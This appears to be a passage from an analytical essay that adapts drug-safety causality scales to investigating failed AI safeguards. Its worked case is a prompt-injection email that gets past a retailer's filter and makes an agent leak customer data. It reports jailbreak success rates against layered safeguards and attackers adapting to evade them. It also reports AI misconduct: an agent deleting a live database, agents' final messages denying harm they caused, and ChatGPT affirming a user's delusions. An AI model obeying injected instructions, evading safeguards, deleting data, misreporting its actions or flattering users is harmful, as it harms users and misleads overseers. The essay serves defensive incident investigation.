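| Substitute a better filter | The better filter would probably have prevented the leak | The better filter missed the email too, or the instruction had another route |

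An investigator can learn more from ablation about safeguards that succeeded. Suppose ten similar emails arrived and only one caused a leak. If the engineers remove the filter and the agent still refuses the other nine, its refusal training was enough to stop them. If it obeys them, the retailer was relying on the filter.

Retraining, which Balendran and colleagues also suggest, is a repair rather than a diagnostic test. It can change many behaviours at once, so if the leaks stop, nobody knows which change stopped them. It can also introduce new faults. Balendran and colleagues want developers to check that the updated model performs no worse on existing data.

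### Questions for medicines that did not work

Naranjo's scale excludes cases where a medicine fails to work, and drug safety has separate tools for those. *Consideraciones acerca del reporte y la evaluación del fallo terapéutico en farmacovigilancia* (Ruíz-Garzón and Calderón-Ospina, 2019) explains why the usual scales don't suit these cases. Many of the questions make no sense when the complaint is that the drug didn't work. For example, an assessor can't usefully ask whether the reaction came back when the patient restarted the drug or took more of it.

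Regulators treat these failures differently too. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* explains that a lack of effect counts as an adverse reaction under international guidelines only if it has a medically significant result. That happens most often with products such as vaccines, anticoagulants, epilepsy drugs and insulin, where failure can threaten a patient's life. Several of these products, like safeguards, exist to prevent harm. For domestic cases, Canada goes further and requires a report within 15 days of any unusual failure of a drug to produce its intended effect.

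In 2006, Kaiser and colleagues published an early questionnaire for drug treatment failures, adapted from the Naranjo scale. *Drug Therapeutic Failures as a Cause of Admission* (Ruiz-Garzón, Rojas-Velandia and Calderon-Ospina, 2019) reports that, among 106 older patients in hospital, the questionnaire rated a failed treatment as a "possible" cause of admission for 40 and a "probable" cause for 12. Ruíz-Garzón and Calderón-Ospina object that the questionnaire only graded how strongly to suspect a drug, when a doctor also needs to know why the drug failed.

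Vaca González, De las Salas Martínez and colleagues (2013), in *Algorithm for the evaluation of therapeutic failure reports*, took up that question. With 12 international experts, they listed the reasons a medicine can seem not to work and turned them into ten questions. The questions cover five kinds of explanation:

- **Misuse.** The doctor may have chosen the wrong drug or dose, or the patient may have missed doses. Some medicines also need a technique that the patient has to learn.
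- **Interaction.** Something else the patient takes may weaken the medicine. Ruíz-Garzón and Calderón-Ospina give the example of a woman who becomes pregnant while taking a contraceptive pill because her doctor has also prescribed carbamazepine for nerve pain.
- **A commercial motive.** A report that singles out a generic or a particular brand may reflect competition between companies. Patients who distrust a generic may also feel worse after switching to it.
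- **Product quality.** The manufacturer may have made a bad batch, or a pharmacy may have stored it badly.
- **True lack of effect.** The medicine may be sound and correctly used but still not work, perhaps because an infection has become resistant. About 30% of people with epilepsy have a form that resists drugs.

The assessor considers misuse and interactions before blaming the manufacturer. That order seems sensible given the results when Vaca González and colleagues tried the algorithm on 50 reports. They attributed 28% to inappropriate use and only 8% to a manufacturing problem. Another 31% lacked the minimum information needed to reach a conclusion.

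Ruiz-Garzón and colleagues later used the algorithm on 18 patients whose treatment had failed so badly that they needed intensive care. They classed ten cases as misuse, two as drug-resistant epilepsy and two as reports with a possible commercial motive. The other four had too little information, even though the researchers had excluded patients with incomplete records. "Misuse" included interactions and poor monitoring, and 18 cases from one hospital are too few to give reliable proportions. Still, neither study supports routinely suspecting the product first.

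Most of the explanations have a close equivalent for the retailer's filter:

| Why the medicine did not work | Why the filter did not work |
|---|---|
| Misuse | The retailer switched it off, connected it to the wrong emails or ignored its alerts |
| Interaction | A translation program rewrote the email before the filter scanned it |
| Commercial motive | A rival filter company made or exaggerated the report |
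| Product quality | The maker released a faulty update, or the retailer was running an outdated copy |
| True lack of effect | The filter was in good order and missed the email, or attackers had learned to evade it |

This list fits a failed safeguard much better than Naranjo's questions do, and it separates the retailer's mistakes from the maker's. It also has a category for reports with too little information.

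The rewritten questions inherit an unclear definition of failure from drug safety. The World Health Organization defines it as the unexpected failure of a drug to produce the effect that earlier research found. Ruíz-Garzón and Calderón-Ospina point out that almost every medicine does less well in ordinary use than in trials, because ordinary patients have other illnesses, take other drugs and forget doses. Under the WHO definition, then, nearly every medicine fails somewhat. A filter that caught 97% of malicious emails in its maker's tests may also catch fewer among real customers' emails, and somebody has to decide how large a shortfall counts as a failure.

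The algorithm also covers only why a medicine failed, and assumes that the patient would have been better off if it had worked. That assumption is reasonable when a patient has a seizure while taking an epilepsy drug. But an attacker may have other emails ready if a filter blocks one, so incident investigators have to ask separately whether a working filter would have prevented the harm.

### An illustrative form

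The illustrative form below combines the two approaches. Its points and cut-offs are invented, and nobody has validated them or the questions.

The investigator first describes, without scoring, the safeguard and its version, the most likely explanation from the therapeutic-failure list, and the comparison. For the filter, the explanation is true lack of effect, and the comparison is the better filter on sale at the time. The approval step has no failure to explain, and its comparison is the same step working as specified.

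Assessors then answer five scored questions about whether the failure caused the harm. Any answer without a log entry, a document or a test result to support it becomes "unknown". This rule borrows from Pittaras and McGregor, whose annotators link their labels to passages in the incident reports and explain their reasoning.

In this fuller version of the email case, the filter's maker had warned about instructions hidden in complaints. When the engineers reran the email with the better filter, the leak did not recur. The email's risk score was so low that no workable threshold would have caught it. Nobody knows whether the attacker had another way in.

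| Question | Yes | No | Unknown | Input filter | Approval step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Was it the safeguard's job to prevent this kind of harm? | +1 | −3 | 0 | Yes: +1 | No, it covers payments: −3 |
| 2. Does it have a documented weakness to this kind of event? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Yes: +1 | No: 0 |
| 3. If investigators repeat the event with the comparison safeguard, does the harm stop? | +3 | −3 | 0 | Yes: +3 | No: −3 |
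| 4. Would the harm probably have happened by another route anyway? | −2 | +2 | 0 | Unknown: 0 | Unknown: 0 |
| 5. Would a stricter but workable setting have stopped the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 | No: 0 | No: 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **+5** | **−6** |

Totals run from −8 to +8. On this form, a total of 5 or more means the failure was a "probable" cause, 1 to 4 a "possible" cause, and 0 or less an "unlikely" one. The filter's failure is therefore a probable cause of the leak, and the approval step's failure is an unlikely one.

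The filter's rating depends on the unknown answer to question 4. If the police found a dozen more emails on the attacker's computer, all worded to pass the better filter too, the answer would become "yes". The total would fall to 3, and the filter's failure would be only a possible cause. If they found that the attacker had no other way in, the total would rise to 7. The investigator should therefore report the score of 5 with its possible range of 3 to 7. The approval step's score could range from −8 to −4, so its rating stays "unlikely" whatever the police find.

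Suppose the retailer had deleted the email, so the engineers never repeated it. The answer to question 3 would also be unknown, and the filter would score 2, or "possible". Its range would run from −3 to 7, covering all three categories. A verdict of "possible" would then give almost no information about the filter. It would be more honest to use the WHO-UMC category "conditional" if the missing evidence might still turn up, or "unassessable" if it can't.

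A low score for the approval step doesn't mean the retailer had all the protections it needed. If its own policy required an employee to approve any reply containing personal data, and nobody had set that up, the missing step would need its own form. Similarly, a rating of "probable" for the filter doesn't mean the filter is inadequate.

The form gives a wrong answer when two safeguards cover separate routes. In the earlier example, the text scanner missed one copy of the instruction and the attachment scanner missed another in a PDF. Repairing the text scanner alone doesn't stop the leak, so the scanner loses 3 points on question 3. It loses another 2 on question 4 because of the PDF, so the same fact is counted twice. With 1 point for question 1 and none for the others, it scores −4. The attachment scanner scores −4 for the same reasons. The form therefore rates both failures as unlikely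 causes, even though the leak happened because both scanners failed. To avoid this, the investigator would have to repair the two scanners together and score them as a pair.

Question 3 carries the most weight and is the one an outside investigator is least likely to be able to answer. Mui and colleagues would still complete a review when the logs are missing or nobody can reproduce the output. They would record the gap as a limitation and, where it matters, as a fault in how the organisation runs its AI that needs its own corrective action. For the retailer, that would mean saving suspicious emails and the versions and settings of the filter and the agent before the next leak.

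## Rerunning an incident with the safeguard changed

Doctors can rarely justify rechallenge, but the retailer's engineers can safely send the malicious email through a test copy of their system hundreds of times. They can also return the system to its state just before the leak, whereas a patient's illness has changed by the time doctors give the drug again.

A *replay* runs the recorded situation again with one safeguard added, removed or changed. It could give investigators better evidence about a single AI incident than drug-safety assessors usually have about a single case. The procedure below is a proposal for incident investigations that combines methods researchers developed for testing AI agents.

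### The procedure

The engineers first restore everything that could affect the outcome: the versions of the model and the filter, the agent's instructions and earlier messages, its tools, and the customer records. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) restores failed runs of office-work agents by repeating every recorded action from the start, and checks that each result matches the record exactly before changing anything.

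The engineers then run the email many times each with the old filter, a repaired filter and no filter. They need the old-filter runs because an agent may avoid the harm on a second try even without a repair. Canale and Soulis took 62 failures that recurred reliably, restarted the agent at a random step and had it repeat its original action there. The agent went on to complete the task in 27.7% of these reruns. An investigator who ran only the repaired version would have credited those recoveries to the repair.

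The engineers should count the leaks by checking the outgoing mail for another customer's address, because the agent's own account is unreliable. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that one model's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

If the engineers suspect two safeguards, they should repair each one separately and then both together because, as with the two scanners, repairing one alone may change nothing. The number of combinations doubles with every extra safeguard, so *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) samples combinations and averages the results. Shah has validated this method only on artificial cases. In one, where two errors together caused a failure, it gave them nearly equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45.

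### Forty leaks in 50 runs

Suppose the engineers run the email 50 times with each version of the filter. The agent and the repaired filter are both language models, so results vary between runs.

| Filter | Leaks in 50 runs | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it was | 40 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| Repaired | 4 | 8% | 3% to 19% |
| Absent | 41 | 82% | 69% to 90% |

The engineers chose which runs used which filter, so the two groups are comparable, which groups drawn from ordinary logs often are not. The lower bound on the probability of necessity is (0.80 − 0.08) / 0.80 = 0.90, and the upper bound is 1. The 95% confidence interval for the lower bound is about 0.74 to 0.96. The engineers could report that the repaired filter would very probably have prevented the leak.

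The old filter did about as badly as no filter, so it gave little or no protection against this email, though it may still stop many others.

Rarer harms take more runs to detect. If the old system leaked in only 1% of runs, the engineers would have a 61% chance of seeing no leaks in 50 runs. They might then wrongly conclude that the incident could not recur.

### Replays of reported incidents

Wang and colleagues have made the largest recent attempt to rerun real incidents. Starting from 253 public reports, they used AI agents to build 108 offline replications of 96 incidents. Most replications had a matched control that removed only the hazard blamed in the report.

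One replication is based on a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database. The report attributed the deletion to the agent's development work sharing a database with the live site. In the replication, running the software's tests wipes the live records, while in the control the same tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

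Across all the replications, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls. These comparisons mostly test hazards, but Wang and colleagues also ran 62 of the replications with safeguards taken from the reports or from the vendors' fixes. In one replication, a tool changes after the user has approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the system stored the approval under the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it checked at every use that the tool's description had not changed. With so few runs, the second safeguard's true failure rate could be almost 20%, but the difference between the two safeguards is far too large to be chance.

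Such tests can be cheap. Each replication cost $3.28 to build, and running a new model through the whole set costs between $0.54 and $47. An investigation would also have to pay staff to recover the records and check the reconstruction.

### Testing filters on recorded conversations

A simpler test is to run a safeguard over the record of an incident and see whether it raises an alarm. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with chatbot failures. They work at Giskard, a company that tests AI systems.

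The researchers reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and news sites. They kept text conversations that could harm the company running the chatbot, provided there was credible evidence and at least a significant part of the exact wording was public. Only 68 conversations qualified. For each one, GPT-4o drafted a corrected version in which the chatbot behaved properly, and the researchers edited it. These versions let them count false alarms.

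They then tested ten moderation systems. For comparison, they also instructed three general-purpose language models to act as moderators.

| System | Harmful conversations flagged, of 68 | Share | Corrected conversations flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 7 | 10% | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 12% | 0 |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 35% | 12 |
| LlamaGuard with PromptGuard | 29 | 43% | 12 |
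| Mistral Moderation | 29 | 43% | 19 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 49% | 1 |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 50% | 17 |
| Lakera | 38 | 56% | 33 |
| LangchainEval | 47 | 69% | 8 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 76% | 35 |
| *Gemini 1.5 Pro* | 51 | 75% | 2 |
| *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* | 60 | 88% | 3 |
| *GPT-4o* | 61 | 90% | 5 |

The table gives false alarms as counts because the published false-positive percentages are shares of all the conversations a system flagged, not of the 68 corrected conversations. LLM Guard had the highest detection rate of the ten moderation systems, but it also flagged about half of the corrected conversations.

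Le Jeune and colleagues suggest several reasons for the misses. More than a third of the incidents they reviewed involved false information, which a filter cannot detect without a source of facts. Some problems emerged only over several messages, and many of the systems could not process a whole conversation. A general filter also lacks information about which promises a particular company allows its chatbot to make.

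Two scoring choices make the filters look better. For systems that could not read whole conversations, the researchers counted a harmful conversation as caught if any message set off the filter, even if the alarm came after the damaging reply, too late to prevent the harm. In the corrected conversations, they checked only the chatbot's messages for these systems, which left out any false alarms about users' messages.

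Hindsight may also explain part of the three general-purpose models' lead over the ordinary filters. The models' instructions listed types of hazard that the researchers had derived from the incidents themselves. Some incidents, such as the offensive posts by Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, were also famous enough that the models may have learned about them in training.

Filters from some of the same families did much better on a set of harmful medical questions in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026). Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked over 98%, and OpenAI's moderation system blocked 46%. The two tests covered different subject matter, so their results could both be right. A filter's detection rate on a benchmark can therefore be a poor guide to whether it would have caught a particular incident.

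Steven Adler, whom Fortune (2025) describes as a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran classifiers that OpenAI had published on a long transcript in which ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of a user called Allan Brooks. According to Futurism, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique. If OpenAI had been running these classifiers, it would have had plenty of warnings. But we would need the rates for ordinary conversations to judge whether the warnings would have stood out, and the warnings would have helped Brooks only if someone had acted on them.

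### Would another layer have caught it?

After the leak, the retailer's manager might say that a second filter would have caught the email. Even if that filter catches 97% of malicious emails, its chance of catching this one may be lower, because an email that has already got past one filter may be unusually hard to detect.

Suppose attackers send 10,000 emails and each filter misses 3%. If the misses are independent, only 9 emails get past both. In general, the share that both miss is:

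p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two filters' miss rates, and φ is the correlation between their misses. φ is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both filters miss exactly the same emails. With a correlation of 0.6, about 184 emails get past both filters. The second filter then catches only 116 of the 300 that the first one missed, or 39%.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, August 2026) measured how often real safeguards miss the same attacks. The researchers put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model. The strongest was a guard model, a separate language model that checks requests and replies. The others were two detectors that read the chat model's internal activity, two filters for unusual text, a prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that compares the model's replies to several altered copies of a request. Automated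 attackers tried to obtain harmful answers to 100 requests, adapting to each safeguard separately. The researchers repeated the experiment three times.

Without a safeguard, 74% of the attacks succeeded. The guard model reduced this to 3%, and the method that alters requests reduced it to 65%. The other five safeguards made no detectable difference.

Among pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the correlations between failures ran from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, because some harmful answers are easier to obtain than others. Allowing for these differences in difficulty removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards. The safeguards fail on many of the same requests, but the experiment can't show that they do so because they work in similar ways.

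The researchers also attacked the six weaker safeguards together. The table compares the result with what someone might have predicted from testing them separately.

| Estimate for the six safeguards | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Multiply the six separate rates, assuming independence | About 14% |
| Count only requests that beat all six separately | 47% |
| Attack all six together | 57% |
| Strongest of the six alone | 65% |

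Six layers worked somewhat better than one, but much worse than they would have if they failed independently. In four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, the two safeguards together did no better than the stronger one alone. The full set of seven layers also refused 83% of harmless requests, whereas the unprotected model refused 8%.

The language model that graded whether attacks had succeeded refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses. A second grader judged 167 of these to be harmful. If the researchers had counted all 240 as safe, they would have understated the attacks' success rate by 7 to 9 points for most of the safeguards. The correlation between two unprotected runs would also have risen from 0.62 to 0.69. Their conclusion about pairs of safeguards would have stayed the same, but an investigator with only 50 runs could easily reach a different verdict by treating missing grades as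 safe.

These results come mainly from one small, older model, and the attackers wanted harmful answers rather than private data. Attacks on a second model, Llama-2, succeeded too rarely to compare pairs usefully. Misses may also overlap less when nobody adapts the attack. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested seven models on prompts from public datasets. Of the prompts that made at least one model respond harmfully, only 3.5% made all seven do so. One model's refusal training may therefore stop a request that another model would answer.

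The manager's claim that the second filter would have caught the email should be tested on that email. If the filter catches it in 48 of 50 runs, the claim is well supported, regardless of how correlated the filters are on average.

### Where a replay can go wrong

A model can give different answers to identical input, even with settings that should remove chance. Alotaibi and Ahmed found differences in 6.3% of responses under such settings. Shah notes that the way a provider's servers group requests can change the results. Investigators can deal with this reasonably well by repeating the run and reporting how often each result occurs, rather than picking out one striking run.

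Mistakes in restoring the system are harder to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the random number generator's position in its sequence, and restoring it removed every difference. An investigator should therefore compare a replay with the original record, not just with other replays.

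The investigation may not need an exact match, though. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 recorded failures. With ordinary settings, 42 matched the record on printed text, database changes and final result. Resetting the random numbers before every step raised this to 68. But most of the extra mismatches under ordinary settings were trivial differences in printed text, such as a login's expiry time. When the text was ignored, 66 replays matched with ordinary settings and 70 with the resets. In the retailer's case, a different timestamp probably wouldn't matter, but a different customer record might.

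The model may no longer be available. Wang and colleagues found 51 replications in which none of their five current models caused the reported harm. Older or weaker models reproduced the harm in 23 of these without any changes, including a mistaken transfer of $441,000 from a digital wallet. If the retailer's developer has retired the model that leaked the address, a replay with its successor can show whether the leak could happen today, but not whether a better filter would have prevented the original leak, especially if the new model refuses the instruction on its own.

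Missing context can also hide the cause. Another 16 of the 51 replications worked only after Wang and colleagues made further changes, such as allowing more steps or restoring details of the product. The remaining 12 never worked, mostly because the reports left out what had led the agent to the harmful step. Context can also change a filter's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding retrieved documents to harmless questions changed the verdicts of input filters in about 14% of cases. If the retailer's filter originally read the email together with the customer's order history, the engineers should test it on both together.

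A replay also holds the attacker's behaviour fixed. When Wang and colleagues tested checks such as lists of permitted actions and spending limits, harm occurred in 26 of 730 sessions across the five models. In a smaller set of replications, they adapted the attack to the check, and harm occurred in 98 of 352. The performance of Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model also varied with the attacker. It let through 3% of attacks from one automated attacker but 19% from another, which had made far fewer attempts. The retailer's repaired filter might therefore stop the recorded email in every replay but delay a determined attacker by only a few minutes.

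Investigators can also keep changing or replacing the safeguard until one version catches the incident. Suppose the engineers try 20 filters, each with a 10% chance of catching an email like this one. If the chances are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one catches it. Reporting only a filter that worked would make the leak look much easier to prevent than it was.

Rules written after an incident can still be useful. In *AIR* (2026), a system wrote safety rules for a coding agent after each incident and tested them on similar tasks. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to 0. This is good evidence that the rules prevent similar incidents, but it doesn't show that anyone would have thought of the rules before the first incident.

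Recognising a failure is also easier for someone who knows that it happened. Canale and Soulis asked models to correct 62 failed runs, first with the whole record and the knowledge that the run had failed, then while watching the run unfold. One model, GPT-6.1 Sol, raised the agent's success rate by 45 percentage points with hindsight but only 31 without it. Three other models showed no clear difference. To limit hindsight, the retailer should choose a filter that was available before the leak, finalise its settings before running the email, and test it on an unlabelled mixture of malicious and honest emails.

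## Whether assessors agree, and whether they are right

Suppose the retailer gives two engineers the same log and asks each how likely it is that the filter's failure caused the leak. If one answers "probable" and the other "possible", the retailer has to decide whose judgement to trust. If both answer "probable", they may still both be wrong. Drug-safety researchers have studied disagreement much more than error, because they can easily compare two verdicts but can rarely find out what caused a patient's rash.

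### What kappa measures

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two assessors give the same verdict. It can mislead, because assessors who both favour one verdict will often agree by chance. Suppose two assessors rate 100 cases. Each answers "probable" 80 times and "possible" 20 times, and they agree on 80 cases:

| | Second assessor: probable | Second assessor: possible |
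|---|---|---|
| First assessor: probable | 70 | 10 |
| First assessor: possible | 10 | 10 |

If they had handed out the same verdicts at random, both would have said "probable" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and "possible" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They would have agreed on 68% of cases without reading any of them. *Kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

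A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Many researchers label ranges of values. Gallagher and colleagues, for example, call 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "good". A *weighted* kappa gives partial credit for ratings that are close, such as "probable" and "definite".

Kappa depends on the cases as well as the assessors. If the two assessors had used each verdict 50 times, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) compared two sets of answers to the Naranjo question about timing. The answers matched in 96.8% of cases, but kappa was only 0.49, because missing dates made nearly every answer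 in both sets a zero. Comparing kappas from studies with very different cases is therefore risky.

### What the scales' developers found

Naranjo and colleagues tested their scale on 63 suspected reactions, drawn at random from 335 published in five medical journals in 1978. Two physicians and four pharmacists first rated the cases using only written definitions of "definite", "probable", "possible" and "doubtful". Pairs of assessors agreed on 41% to 57% of cases, with kappas between 0.21 and 0.37.

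Six weeks later the same six assessors rated the same cases with the ten-question scale. Agreement rose to between 83% and 92%, and kappa to between 0.69 and 0.86. Four months after that they used the scale again, and each gave the same verdict as before in 80% to 97% of cases.

This is a large improvement, and the third round makes it unlikely that the second round's result was due to chance. But some of the gain may have come from practice, because everyone used the definitions first and the scale afterwards, and no comparison group rated the cases twice with the definitions alone. The cases were also unusually well documented, since doctors had written them up for publication. In a smaller test on 28 cases from a Toronto hospital, three physicians' scores still correlated well, at 0.76 to 0.87.

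The Liverpool tool's results were less consistent. The seven people who developed it also tested it, on three sets of cases:

| Cases | Naranjo scale, kappa | Liverpool tool, kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 40 children's cases that the team had used to design the tool | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 37 published cases, chosen at random from one journal | Not tested | 0.43 |
| 40 new children's cases | 0.44 | 0.60 |

The 0.60 is the figure that favours the new tool, but Gallagher and colleagues admit they can't explain why it is higher than the other two. They suggest the assessors had become more experienced. The published cases also mostly concerned adults, whereas five of the seven assessors worked with children.

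On the new cases, pairs of assessors gave identical verdicts about as often with the Naranjo scale as with the Liverpool tool. The Naranjo scale has the lower kappa because 98% of its verdicts were "possible" or "probable", which makes agreement by chance more likely. For the same reason, assessors using it were seldom more than one category apart. With the Liverpool tool, it was more common for one assessor to choose "definite" and another "possible" for the same case.

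### An independent test

*Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) tested the Liverpool tool in Cape Town, where nobody had helped develop it. Four assessors rated 48 pairs of a drug and an event, taken from the records of adults in four South African hospitals. For each pair, two assessors chosen at random used the Liverpool tool and the other two used the WHO-UMC categories. Because no assessor rated the same pair with both methods, memory of a case could not affect the comparison.

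The assessors agreed on 34 of the 48 cases with the WHO-UMC categories (kappa 0.61, confidence interval 0.43 to 0.80) and on 22 with the Liverpool tool (kappa 0.27, confidence interval 0.07 to 0.46). Both intervals are wide, but agreement was higher with the looser WHO-UMC categories, even though structured scales are meant to improve agreement.

The assessors recorded their routes through the flowchart, so Mouton and colleagues could see where the assessors disagreed. Two questions that required judgement caused most of the disagreement. One was how likely an underlying disease was to have caused the event. The odds that a clinician would answer "low" were about five times those for a pharmacist. The other was whether objective evidence supported the drug's suspected mechanism of harm. One pharmacist gave seven of the nine "yes" answers to that question.

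The flowchart also discards information, because an early answer can send an assessor down a path that skips the questions about rechallenge or earlier reactions. This happened in about half of the assessments. All four assessors said that the tool had pushed them towards "probable" when they thought a case was "definite". In three cases, including one of bleeding in a patient on the blood thinner warfarin, both WHO-UMC assessors chose "definite" while both Liverpool assessors ended at "probable".

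The comparison was slightly uneven because all four assessors were used to judging cases as a whole and had practised with the Liverpool tool on only ten cases. More training might have narrowed the gap. The assessors also came from one department, which may have given them similar habits of judgement.

Mouton and colleagues cite two later studies in which other assessors agreed about as well without the Naranjo scale as with it.

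Mouton and colleagues cite a 2008 count of 34 methods for assessing causality, and Gallagher and colleagues quote a systematic review's conclusion that no method had proved consistent and reproducible. A more recent review, *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*, still finds no universally accepted method.

### Why developers agree more than outsiders

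The people who develop a scale spend months discussing what its questions mean, but outsiders who use it have only the written instructions. The Liverpool team met repeatedly to discuss the cases its members disagreed on, and it acknowledges the danger of "group-think".

Assessors can agree more after discussing their differences. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts rated cases with the WHO-UMC categories. In a first trial, they missed the modest target of a kappa of 0.5 with no three-way splits. After discussing their differences, they reached 0.64 on new cases, and then 0.76 in the main study. The categories had not changed, so most of the improvement probably came from the experts settling on a common reading of them.

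Without that kind of preparation, specialists can disagree badly. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* cites a 2007 study in which five senior experts independently judged 31 cases, with a kappa of 0.05. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) describes three reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who classified reports on a five-point scale. Even after the researchers merged the five points into two, all three reviewers agreed on only 61% of reports, compared with the 25% expected if each had chosen by coin toss.

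Developers also tend to choose easier cases. Published case reports are more complete than routine hospital notes. The Liverpool team's cases came from a study of suspected drug reactions, so hardly any were rated "unlikely", compared with a third of the verdicts in Cape Town. And developers can keep revising a tool until the results satisfy them. The Liverpool team redesigned its tool after an earlier version had kappas of only 0.27 and 0.13 on two sets of ten cases.

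A form for failed safeguards would face the same problems. If its designers tested it on incidents they had already discussed, they would learn little about how a regulator or a customer's lawyer would use it. It would be better to have people who did not help write the form apply it to ordinary, incomplete incident reports.

### Agreement without accuracy

Naranjo and colleagues acknowledged that assessors could agree among themselves but "they could also all be wrong". They had no definite standard to compare the verdicts with, so they looked for indirect evidence that the verdicts were right. The six assessors' verdicts matched the consensus of three experts in 79% to 84% of cases, and their scores correlated with those from an older method.

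This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the three experts had helped write the scale and reached their consensus using the conventional definitions it was supposed to improve on. The older method also covered many of the same things. If doctors in 1981 generally overestimated how much timing reveals, all of these comparisons would still have given good results.

Kappa is a poor guide to accuracy. The Liverpool team's first prototype labelled far too many cases "definite", yet its kappa was 0.51, slightly higher than the finished tool's kappa on its first 40 cases.

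Changing the points on a scale can also change many verdicts without affecting agreement. Suppose Naranjo's question about timing gave 5 points for a "yes" instead of 2. Many "possible" cases would become "probable", but two assessors who gave the same answers would still reach the same verdict. Agreement therefore can't show that 2 is the right number, which the designers chose by judgement.

Assessors can also agree because information is missing. In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, human assessors applied the Naranjo scale to 723 reports from the FDA's database. The reports never recorded toxic drug levels, the effects of changing the dose or the patient's earlier reactions, so the assessors always scored 0 on those three questions. They also scored 0 on the timing question in 99% of cases, because the treatment dates were missing. Assessors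 will agree almost perfectly on questions they can't answer from the reports, but this leaves very few questions that can distinguish one case from another, and most verdicts end up as "possible" or "doubtful".

The question about other possible causes does distinguish between cases, but assessors also disagree about it most. It caused the most disagreement in Naranjo's original study, and a similar question divided the clinicians and pharmacists in Cape Town. In the 2007 study of senior experts, kappa for the search for causes other than the drug was 0.12. The illustrative form for safeguards includes a similar question, whether the harm would probably have happened by another route. Investigators should expect to disagree about it, however carefully it is worded.

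Trying to remove all such disagreement may be a mistake. Mouton and colleagues mention the criticism that maximising agreement suppresses valuable information. If one investigator thinks the attacker had another way in and a second disagrees, a report that gives both views and the reasons for each is more useful than one that records "probable" because a rule forced them to agree.

### Language models as assessors

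The FDA received more than two million reports in 2025, far more than experts can assess. Several groups have therefore tested whether language models can assess them. Nearly all of these groups measure success by agreement with human experts, so a correct answer counts against a model when the experts were wrong.

Early results from language models were poor. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* describes a 2025 test in which GPT-3.5 followed the World Health Organization's procedure in only 34% of 150 reports about COVID-19 vaccines. In *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues (2026) tried three small models trained on medical text. The best combination of model, instructions and scale matched the experts' final category in 64% of 150 reports. The study's two human experts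 agreed on every question in every report, but it would be unwise to treat their answers as the truth, given how often experts disagree elsewhere.

Ha and colleagues tested larger models on 337 judgements with the WHO-UMC categories, using the majority view of their three experts as the standard. Across four models and six versions of the instructions, kappa ranged from 0.37 to 0.64. The best configuration, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the majority view about 80% of the time. The experts had rated 61% of the pairs "unlikely", so always giving that answer would have scored 61%.

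Gemini did well at the ends of the scale and badly in the middle. It recognised 90% of the "unlikely" cases but only 28% of the "possible" ones, and it put most of the rest in the categories on either side. This is a serious weakness for incident work, where thin evidence will often make "possible" the right answer. Repeated runs agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.92, but getting the same verdict five times would not show an investigator that it was correct, because the model can make the same mistake each time.

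GPT-5.2 did worse with the Naranjo scale. In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, its category matched the human assessors' in 45 of 100 cases. Judging from the published percentages, the assessors had rated 65 of those cases "possible", so a program that always answered "possible" would have agreed with them more often. The model and the assessors disagreed partly because the model often inferred from context that the event had followed the drug, while the assessors required dates and scored 0 without them. Either policy is defensible, but the study counted the model's as an error.

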